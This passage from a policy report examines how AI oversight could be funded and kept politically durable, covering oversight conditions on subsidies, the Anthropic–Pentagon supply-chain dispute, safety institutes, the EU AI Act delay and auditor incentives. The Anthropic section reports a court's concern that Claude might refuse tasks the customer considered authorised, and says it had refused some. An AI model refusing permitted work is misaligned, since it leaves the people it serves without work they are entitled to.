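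Industry can fund the payments instead of taxpayers. Cigarette companies financed the tobacco buyout, and Srivastav and Zaehringer discuss a proposal to make the remaining coal plants pay for closures in proportion to their emissions. Similarly, a levy on AI companies that continued operating could fund payments to those that stopped. Because the first firms to stop would receive money from their rivals, the levy might also divide the industry.

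### Who pays for unused power plants

A utility that builds a power station for a data centre can be left with a stranded asset. US regulators usually let utilities recover the cost of approved plants, even if demand is lower than expected. When states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, many let utilities add charges to customers' bills to pay for plants that had become uneconomic. If AI slows down, households could pay for unneeded power stations in the same way.

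Contracts can move much of that risk to the data-centre operator, as Dominion Energy's terms in Virginia do. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator required large new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The operator might be unable to pay, so a utility may also demand a deposit or a guarantee from a wealthier parent company.

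A power station usually outlasts its contract. In August 2025, Louisiana approved three gas plants to serve a huge data centre for Meta, which had agreed to a 15-year contract. If the plants last 30 years and lose value evenly, half their cost will remain when the contract ends. If Meta doesn't renew it and other customers don't need the electricity, those customers could still have to pay for the plants.

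When a developer builds its own power station, as at the Stargate site in Shackelford County, its investors and lenders bear most of the loss. They might lose little from a limit on training alone, because chips that serve customers also need a lot of electricity. If a cap shut down part of the site, they could still sell the spare power as long as the station was connected to the grid, and they might sell it quickly in a state short of electricity.

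## Oversight conditions on subsidies and government contracts

Germany paid coal companies to close, but a government can also pay companies to accept oversight while they keep operating. Conditionality means giving public money or contracts only to recipients that accept stated obligations, such as testing a model before release or reporting serious incidents. If conditionality works, spending on AI could create support for oversight as well as for construction.

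### Why a temporary condition might last

In Coate and Morris's lobbying model, a lender such as the World Bank can permanently end a wasteful subsidy by paying a government to withhold it for one period. If the loan is worth L to citizens, the politician will require L/γ more from the firm to grant the subsidy, where γ is the weight the politician puts on personal income. With γ at 0.5, a loan worth 5 raises the politician's price by 10, possibly beyond what the firm will pay.

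Other scholars were more pessimistic. Coate and Morris quote Robert Bates, who observed in 1985 that African governments had changed their policies to get foreign money. He expected powerful groups to win back the favours they had lost once prosperity returned.

The model's condition binds a government, so applying the argument to a company requires a further step. Suppose a subsidy requires an AI developer to build and run a secure testing unit, at a cost of 10 up front and 2 a year. Before building the unit, the developer would save 12 in the first year if the condition were repealed. Once the unit is built, it would save only 2 a year, so it has less reason to lobby for repeal.

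But the developer still has no reason to defend the condition. In the original model, a firm that has moved must pay again to move back, whereas a developer can close its testing unit. The developer would defend the condition only if repeal helped its rivals. For example, if newcomers also had to spend 10 on testing, an established developer might gain 3 a year from weaker competition, which is more than the 2 it spends.

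The argument fails if most of the cost of complying recurs. A developer that accepts a limit on training gives up revenue every year, so it gains as much from ending the limit in the fifth year as in the first. Conditions are also weak if officials can waive them, or once the company has received all its money. A new government may also want the companies it pays to do something different.

### The CHIPS Act's conditions

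Congress wrote some conditions into the CHIPS Act itself, and the Commerce Department added others when it invited applications in February 2023. Four of them show how differently conditions can fare:

| Condition | Origin | What recipients accepted | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in China | The act | No material expansion of chip-making there for ten years, with exceptions for older chips | Kept, including in Intel's revised agreement |
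| Repayment for delay | The act | Returning up to the whole award after missing agreed dates, unless the cause was beyond their control | Lost its force for Intel, which has no milestones left to miss |
| Profit sharing | Commerce Department | For grants above $150 million, sharing returns well above forecast, up to 75 per cent of the grant | Removed for Intel when the government took shares |
| Childcare | Commerce Department | For grants above $150 million, a plan to help factory and construction workers find affordable childcare | Under review from early 2025 |

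The limits on expansion in China are the easiest to monitor. Companies must tell the department about planned expansions, and its 2023 rules generally treat an increase of more than 5 per cent in an advanced factory's capacity as material. A company that breaks the limits can lose its whole award, and the tax credit carries a similar ten-year rule. By July 2026 no company had publicly lost a factory award, perhaps because the limits worked or because US export controls already made expansion in China difficult. Politicians in both parties would probably object if the government dropped the limits.

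The requirement to repay money for delays had the same legal basis but proved easier to avoid. The government didn't need to repeal it for Intel, because officials could redefine what counted as finishing the work. A law that required AI developers to pass a safety test would have the same weakness if officials could change the test in a private agreement.

The government gained financially by replacing Intel's profit-sharing terms with shares. The old terms could have returned at most three-quarters of Intel's $7.9 billion award, or about $5.9 billion, and the shares have gained far more than that. But shares give the government an interest in Intel's profits, which is a poor substitute for a condition on the company's conduct.

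The childcare requirement was the most vulnerable condition because it came from a department's funding notice and served a goal of the previous government. In February 2025, GlobalWafers, a supplier with an award, said officials were reviewing conditions that conflicted with Trump's orders. Few parents have a place at a company-backed nursery, and if one closed, they would probably complain to the company before complaining to Congress.

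### Rules for buying AI

Federal agencies can set conditions as customers too. In September 2024, President Biden's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-18 on buying AI. For systems that could affect people's rights or safety, it told agencies to get enough information from suppliers to evaluate and monitor the AI, and to require the suppliers to report serious incidents.

These rules applied to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 23 March 2025. Trump's budget office replaced them on 3 April, so suppliers had hardly begun to comply under new contracts. By Coate and Morris's reasoning, such a short-lived condition should have little lasting effect.

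The replacement, M-25-22, kept more of the earlier approach than the change of government might suggest. A companion memorandum still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards, although senior officials can waive these steps. The new purchasing rules give more weight to American suppliers and to ease of switching suppliers. They also bar companies from using non-public government data to train commercial models without permission.

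In December 2025, the budget office added a condition that language models agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. The executive order behind it required agencies to make suppliers pay for removing a model that broke the terms. This penalty is stronger than those in many safety proposals, but judging whether a model is neutral is much harder than checking whether its developer reported an accident.

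These memoranda mostly concern how agencies use AI, for instance to decide who receives a benefit. They exclude national security systems and give the government little control over which models companies train. They would help AI safety mainly by making testing and incident reporting routine for suppliers, which could then offer the same terms to other customers at little extra cost.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

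In 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its contracts to remove a supplier's restrictions. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits technically.

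In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

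On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. He had threatened to respond to a refusal either by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or by using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The label would have treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while compelling it to supply Claude would have treated it as essential.

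On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. Government lawyers later narrowed its reach, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Negotiations also continued, and on 4 March the official whose memorandum had justified the designation emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were very close to an agreement.

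The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the law on supply chain risks. She permanently blocked the designation under that law but left the department free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk reported. She had already said in her temporary order in March (Lin, 2026) that the department didn't have to use Claude.

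On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

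The two courts also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the department was running it. In Washington, the government no longer disputed this, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges there thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. While the ruling stands, contractors that rely on Claude for defence work risk breaking their contracts.

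Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed several rulings that had favoured the executive.

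The government has a serious argument about control, but it supports choosing another supplier more clearly than it supports banning contractors from using Anthropic in their own defence work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, contends that a military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. A commander who discovers mid-operation that a model won't perform a task has a real problem, whatever the developer's reasons.

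The department's leverage came partly from competition. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. The designation then threatened far more than the $200 million agreement. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still kept its two restrictions, but a smaller company might not have survived trying to do the same.

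Anthropic's supporters in court included 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians asked for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Many of these supporters had reason to oppose the punishment whatever they thought of the two restrictions. Anthropic argued that the ruling would expose other companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A company that only lost a contract over its safety terms would probably attract much less support.

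The appeals ruling could also put safety conditions in conflict with military contracts. A law might require developers to train their models to refuse certain dangerous tasks, while a military customer might treat the same refusals as a security risk. Legislators could avoid the conflict by stating which rule takes priority, or by requiring tests and incident reports, which don't restrict what the customer may do.

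### Broadband money and state AI laws

Federal politicians have also tried to use conditions to prevent regulation. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. His final version applied to a new $500 million fund, though critics feared it would also endanger the $42.45 billion that Congress had provided in 2021. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

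Trump revived the idea in an executive order that December. It told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money that states had not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed. That money was about half of the original fund. The order criticised a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination by name.

A condition of this kind has much weaker legal support than the CHIPS Act's limits in China. The 2021 broadband law doesn't mention AI regulation, and the Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants to states must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. The condition would also give the federal government less leverage over states with little leftover money to lose.

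Monitoring would be easy because state laws are public. Governors and legislators who wanted both the money and their laws would object to the condition, and rural areas that hoped to benefit might object too. AI companies would gain from the condition without spending anything to comply.

Even a brief period of pressure could have lasting effects. If a state delayed an AI law for two years, companies wouldn't hire the staff or build the systems needed to comply. They would still face the full cost when legislators tried again, so they would have as much reason as before to oppose the law.

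### Safety conditions on land, power and computing time

In January 2025, Biden ordered federal agencies to lease land for large AI data centres. Developers would have to pay for construction, meet strict security standards and evaluate the national security implications of models they developed there. The order came close to directly exchanging government support for AI safety measures. Trump revoked it in July, before any developer had built a data centre under it, so no company or tester had invested in meeting its terms. Chen notes that Trump kept the idea of leasing federal land and that the Energy Department has selected four sites.

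The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a similar exchange, in which the federal government would offer faster permits and other help to developers that protect their models against theft. Chen's analysis suggests that permits might be more persuasive than money, because AI companies have plenty of private capital but the United States doesn't produce enough electricity for all the data centres they want to build.

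The earlier data centre example gives a rough measure of this leverage. Waiting a year cost the company 15 in lost revenue, so it would accept safety conditions costing up to 15 in return for federal land that let it open a year sooner than any other site. It would accept almost no such costs if a private site were available just as quickly. A cash subsidy of 15 would secure the same agreement even from a company that was going to build anyway, but taxpayers would then be paying only for the safety work.

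The main forms of public support differ in other ways too:

| Public support | Leverage over frontier developers | Monitoring | Who might object if the condition ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land | High only if it saves time | Inspectors can visit, but models can move elsewhere | Security agencies |
| Permits and grid connections | High where power is scarce | Officials can check the site more easily than the models | Neighbours, mainly over bills and water |
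| State tax relief | Moderate, since many would build anyway | Weak, because the recipient may only rent out the building | Few people beyond testers |
| Public computing time | Low, because they have their own chips | Strong, because the operator can see who uses the machines | Researchers and testers who work there |

State tax relief shows the monitoring problem. Virginia's officials had not even checked the job figures that data-centre operators reported. Testing AI models would require different expertise. A data centre's owner might also have no right to inspect its tenant's models, so an oversight condition would have to apply to the AI developer as well as the owner.

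Public computing centres could demand safety tests more easily, but mostly from universities and smaller companies. The EU's planned gigafactories might attract larger developers, but the lack of early bids shows that a buyer's leverage is limited. Expensive safety conditions could have discouraged bidders further, although simple incident reporting probably would not have.

Chip exports offer stronger leverage because a foreign developer may have no good alternative. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its AI ties with China in return for American chips. The United States could similarly require secure facilities or outside testing before it approved later shipments. Regular shipments would let it enforce the terms repeatedly, whereas a government has little influence after awarding a single grant or tax exemption.

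A federal tax credit for data centres, which OpenAI has requested, would be a larger opportunity to attach oversight conditions at home. Congress could make developers repay the credit if they failed to report serious incidents, much as chipmakers must repay their own tax credit if they expand in China. Developers would probably accept such a minor obligation in return for a credit worth a large share of their building costs. They would be much less likely to accept a limit on training, and any that objected could refuse the credit and build with private money.

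## Safety institutions and the groups that might defend them

If a government closed its AI testing institute, the staff would lose their jobs and a few contractors would lose work. Other people could not identify an accident the institute had spared them, so its defenders would have to be people who earn money from oversight, use the institute's results or have already been harmed by AI.

### Why airline deregulation lasted and tax reform eroded

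The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied six reforms with a similar problem in his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*. Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms* that they were made for the general public, without support from powerful interest groups and often against their wishes. Patashnik argues that passing such a reform and sustaining it require different things. Public attention fades after the vote, while the groups that lost keep lobbying.

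Until 1978, a federal board controlled which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress ended this control and set a date for the board to close, so airlines couldn't ask it to restore their protection. Airlines also had to reorganise to compete, and older carriers that couldn't adapt merged or went out of business, according to Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. The companies with the most reason to want the old system back had therefore changed or disappeared.

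The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 per cent and removed many tax breaks. But Congress kept its existing procedures for tax bills, so lobbyists could ask for each tax break separately. George H. W. Bush, who was vice-president when the act passed, sought new corporate tax breaks as president. *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform* (Mehrotra and Bayer, 2019) describes how rates rose and many of the old breaks returned within a decade, though the tax code never fully reverted. *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of Patashnik's book, cites a presidential panel that counted more than 15,000 changes to the code by 2005.

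AI oversight looks more like the tax reform, since a few developers pay for a benefit that everyone shares. Patashnik and Zelizer see two ways for such a reform to win lasting support. It can change institutions so that they favour the common interest, or give service providers enough money that they want to protect their "spoils". AI auditors could become such providers.

The money has to be large enough for the recipients to care about it. In the 1960s, the Model Cities programme was supposed to test intensive help for about a dozen poor cities. Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total funding. Each place received so little that nobody fought for the programme, and it was merged into another funding scheme a few years later. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, therefore want analysts to judge a proposal partly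 by whether it will create supporters after it passes.

### A regulator built to resist pressure

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. The bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, so Congress can't defund it by refusing a yearly budget. Callander, who favours an independent agency for AI, asks how different finance might look if the CFPB had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the bureau had a chance to build a reputation as a trusted consumer advocate and gain power over time.

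The bureau's design protected it better from Congress than from the president. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents could fire its director at will. Donald Trump fired the director in February 2025, and the acting director, Russell Vought, soon made plans to cut about 90 per cent of the staff. The budget law passed that July, which also ended many clean-energy credits, nearly halved the cap on the bureau's funding.

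In November 2025, the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could fund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) only out of profits, and the Fed was making a loss. The bureau said it would stop asking for money. A judge ordered it to keep asking, and in January 2026 it requested $145 million, as Asianet Newsable's *US CFPB Asks $145M From Fed To Carry Out Its Authorities* reports. On 25 September, a court in Oregon became the third to reject the argument and the first to find a breach of the constitution, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

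The bureau's most effective defenders have been people who could sue. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the bureau's staff, won an order in March 2025 that blocked mass layoffs. Vought then proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). In June 2026, an appeals court sent that plan back to the original judge and refused to let the layoffs begin.

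More than 20 states brought the Oregon case. Their attorneys general use the bureau's data and its complaints system, which received 3 million complaints in 2024. The bureau has returned more than $21 billion to consumers over 14 years, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026). That is less than $5 a year for each American, a loss few people would notice. A state legal office, by contrast, has lawyers, a use for the data and an elected head who can claim credit for winning.

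The lawsuits have kept the bureau open, but it is much weaker. Its workforce had already fallen by almost a third, from about 1,723, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court*. The administration also found other ways to shrink it. In May 2026 the bureau said it would move all staff to Washington, which would probably make many resign, and in June Trump nominated a vocal critic to run it (Cai, 2026, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*).

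An AI agency designed like the CFPB would be just as vulnerable if its head had to request the money each quarter. An automatic payment would be safer. The CFPB's defenders could also point to specific duties Congress had given it, such as handling complaints. Courts would find it much harder to enforce a general instruction to promote safe AI.

### The American and British institutes

The main AI safety institutions vary widely in size and legal protection:

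| Institution or law | Resources | Legal basis | Direct beneficiaries | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | $10 million a year | Executive decision | Staff, and developers that want federal testing | No permanent head, no longer publishing its research |
| UK institute | About £66 million a year | Government decision | Staff, security officials, developers | Testing models and publishing results |
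| EU AI Act | AI Office with over 125 staff in 2025 | EU law | Assessors, and people exposed to high-risk systems | Many duties delayed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Illinois and California audit laws | Mainly private auditors | State law | Auditors | Too new to have an established profession behind them |

President Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. Congress didn't act before Donald Trump took office.

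In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation abroad. The center kept testing models for dangers such as help with cyber attacks and biological weapons.

Its leadership has been less stable. The government hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, the administration was reportedly planning to move three senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

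By November the institute had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), published five days after the midterms, says officials had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, and that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

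The institute still has some defenders. Members of Congress asked in August why it had stopped publishing, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give it more money and support. In June, the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the institute in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

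The British institute has about eight times the budget of the American one, but its legal position is hardly stronger. Parliament has never established it in law, and developers give it early access to their models voluntarily. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also narrowed the institute's focus towards crime and national security and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. But the institute kept enough technical staff to produce work that officials and companies use.

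That difference in resources probably matters more than the similar name changes. An organisation that publishes respected tests gives researchers, journalists and other governments a reason to complain if the tests stop. The American institute is losing that protection by keeping its work private. But political circumstances also differ. Britain's government has mostly supported its institute, so nobody knows how well the institute would survive a hostile government.

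### Europe's delay

The EU AI Act has a much stronger legal basis than either institute, since the European Parliament and national governments must both agree to any change. In 2026 they agreed to delay part of it. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the changes took effect on 27 July, just before the August 2026 deadline.

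In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on obligations under the EU's AI Act, including those for the most capable general-purpose models. Consumer organisations, trade unions and digital rights groups opposed weakening the law, and in November 127 organisations signed a joint statement against the European Commission's wider package of changes.

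The companies had a practical argument for delay, because European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that would show firms how to comply. The companies got delays of 16 and 12 months instead of the two years they wanted. The duties most closely related to frontier AI safety, those on general-purpose models, had applied since August 2025 and stayed in force.

The same law added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or images of child sexual abuse. Around the beginning of the year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real women and children. Legislators could point to these victims, while few people could yet say they had missed out on a job because hiring software had not been assessed.

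The delay could also leave the remaining rules with fewer future supporters. Companies that prepared for August 2026 now have less to gain from it, and assessors have to wait for work. In 1939, by contrast, Congress brought forward the first monthly Social Security pensions from 1942 to 1940, partly because a rival scheme that already paid benefits was winning more support.

### Audits in Illinois and California

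Illinois and California could help create a private constituency for oversight. Illinois requires audits of AI developers, which gives auditors business that depends on the law. California has a registry for AI auditors. The registry bill, as introduced in 2025, required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits under state law, limited their other dealings with the companies they audit, and let the public report misconduct.

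A registry makes auditors easier to organise as well as supervise, since it shows who has a stake in the rules. But the market for auditing frontier developers may be too small to support much lobbying. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, auditors would earn $50 million in revenue and, at a 10 per cent margin, have $5 million in annual profit to protect. By comparison, the industry super PAC Leading the Future began with $140 million.

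If legislators extended audits to 2,000 companies that use AI, at $200,000 each, auditors' revenue would rise to $400 million. Auditors would have much more reason to defend the law, but the companies would have a reason to fight it. Congress could also override the state laws before many auditors had built a business around them.

### Who has acted so far

AI auditing has begun to attract advocates. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote independent audits of frontier developers. The institute doesn't sell audits itself. The accounting profession shows that even a group that profits from a rule may not protect all of it. Congress began requiring outside audits of companies' internal financial controls in 2002, and accounting firms earned large fees from them. The requirement still applies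 to big companies, but Congress permanently exempted many smaller ones in 2010.

Insurers have defended safety rules when accidents cost them money. In 1981, Ronald Reagan's administration dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified its decision. In 2025, by contrast, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An insurer that refuses to cover a risk has less reason to campaign for rules that reduce it, but businesses that can't get cover may demand better testing.

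Security firms have lobbied mainly for the freedom to test. In 2024 the Hacking Policy Council, whose members include HackerOne, supported a proposed copyright exemption to protect researchers who probe AI systems for flaws, but the US Copyright Office rejected it. Compliance staff show less sign of political action. The International Association of Privacy Professionals trains many of them and offers a certificate in AI governance, but it takes no side on policy. Compliance staff are more likely to have influence by advising their employers against dismantling a system that already works.

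Developers that have paid to comply with safety rules make unreliable allies. Anthropic already published a safety plan when it endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish such plans. Companies may also want federal testing partly because it could replace stricter state rules. Patashnik and Zelizer found similarly mixed motives in banking. Banks spent heavily to comply with the 2010 financial reforms, but they seemed to prefer a diluted law to full preservation or repeal. A diluted law would allow their most profitable and risky investments while leaving enough oversight to give them political cover.

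Organised workers helped save the CFPB because union members would have lost their jobs if it had closed. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it, and some employees have since raised money for candidates who favour oversight. Most unions that deal with AI concentrate on jobs, pay and surveillance at work, so they may have little interest in testing whether AI models could help people make biological weapons.

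Victims' families have had more success. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. She sued the company behind it, testified to the US Senate and supported a California law on companion chatbots that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. Families like hers can explain a danger in a way few auditors could. But a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no victims to campaign against it, so families' efforts will tend to strengthen rules on familiar harms first.

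Concerned voters matter most when someone in office can act for them. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate later rejected the ban. Like the states that defended the CFPB, the attorneys general were protecting their own powers as well as the public. The people who opposed data centres in the midterms could add votes for safety institutions, but most of them want lower bills or quieter neighbourhoods.

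So far the strongest defenders of safety institutions have had a job, a legal power or a personal loss at stake. Companies that might profit from AI oversight have done less, perhaps because most of that market doesn't exist yet.

### Promises that only the company can enforce

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

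Critics complained when Anthropic dropped its old pledge, but nobody outside the company had a legal right to stop it. Customers could still use Claude, and no auditor lost a contract. Yet in late 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model, even though the pledge no longer applied. The written promise was therefore a poor guide to the company's conduct, which depended more on its leaders' judgement and its commercial position, both of which can change.

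SB 53 would give outsiders slightly more influence over a similar promise. It requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no comparable penalty. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The companies had also made voluntary safety promises under Biden, but the next administration still changed the institute that received their information.

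The accord could still create a defender if the external auditors became established and investors came to expect their reports. But a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law, so the auditor would have a strong incentive to please it. The new White House office that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force doesn't solve this problem, because he or his successor could close it. After the midterms, the White House said he had also commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. The report may lead to a stronger policy, but it would not bind developers.

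### When defenders want the wrong thing

An auditor whose business depends on a safety law may care more about fees than safety. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. AI auditors could similarly campaign for frequent, expensive inspections while avoiding criticism that might lose them a client.

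Paying auditors differently can reduce this conflict. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

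AI auditors paid from a central fund would lose work if a government repealed the audit law, so they would have the same reason to defend it as auditors paid by developers, but they wouldn't need to please a particular developer. This arrangement would be harder to run for AI, because few people can test a frontier model well and many of them have worked for the companies they would inspect.

Large companies may also defend rules because their rivals can't afford to comply. After Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites shared data with fewer outside technology companies, and Google gained market share. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among these suppliers rose by 17 per cent in the short run. Requiring expensive AI audits could similarly help the biggest developers gain market share.

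Legislators can limit the problem by exempting smaller companies. SB 53 exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from most of its duties, however powerful their models are. This protects competition, but a dangerous model from a small company could get less oversight. A threshold based on a model's abilities would match the danger better, but someone would have to test the model to know whether the rule applied.

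A rule with strong defenders can also outlast its usefulness. Auditors who had trained hundreds of people to run one test would have a reason to resist a better test, just as the airlines once benefited from controls that kept out competitors. Regular reviews would let legislators correct the rule, but they would also give its opponents chances to weaken it. Europe's delay shows how a real technical problem can provide such a chance.

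One compromise is to require outside testing by law but let a regulator update the method. Auditors would then have less reason to resist a change in the test, because they could keep their market. Firms that had specialised in the old method might still object, so the regulator would need enough money and expertise of its own to judge whether their objections were sound.
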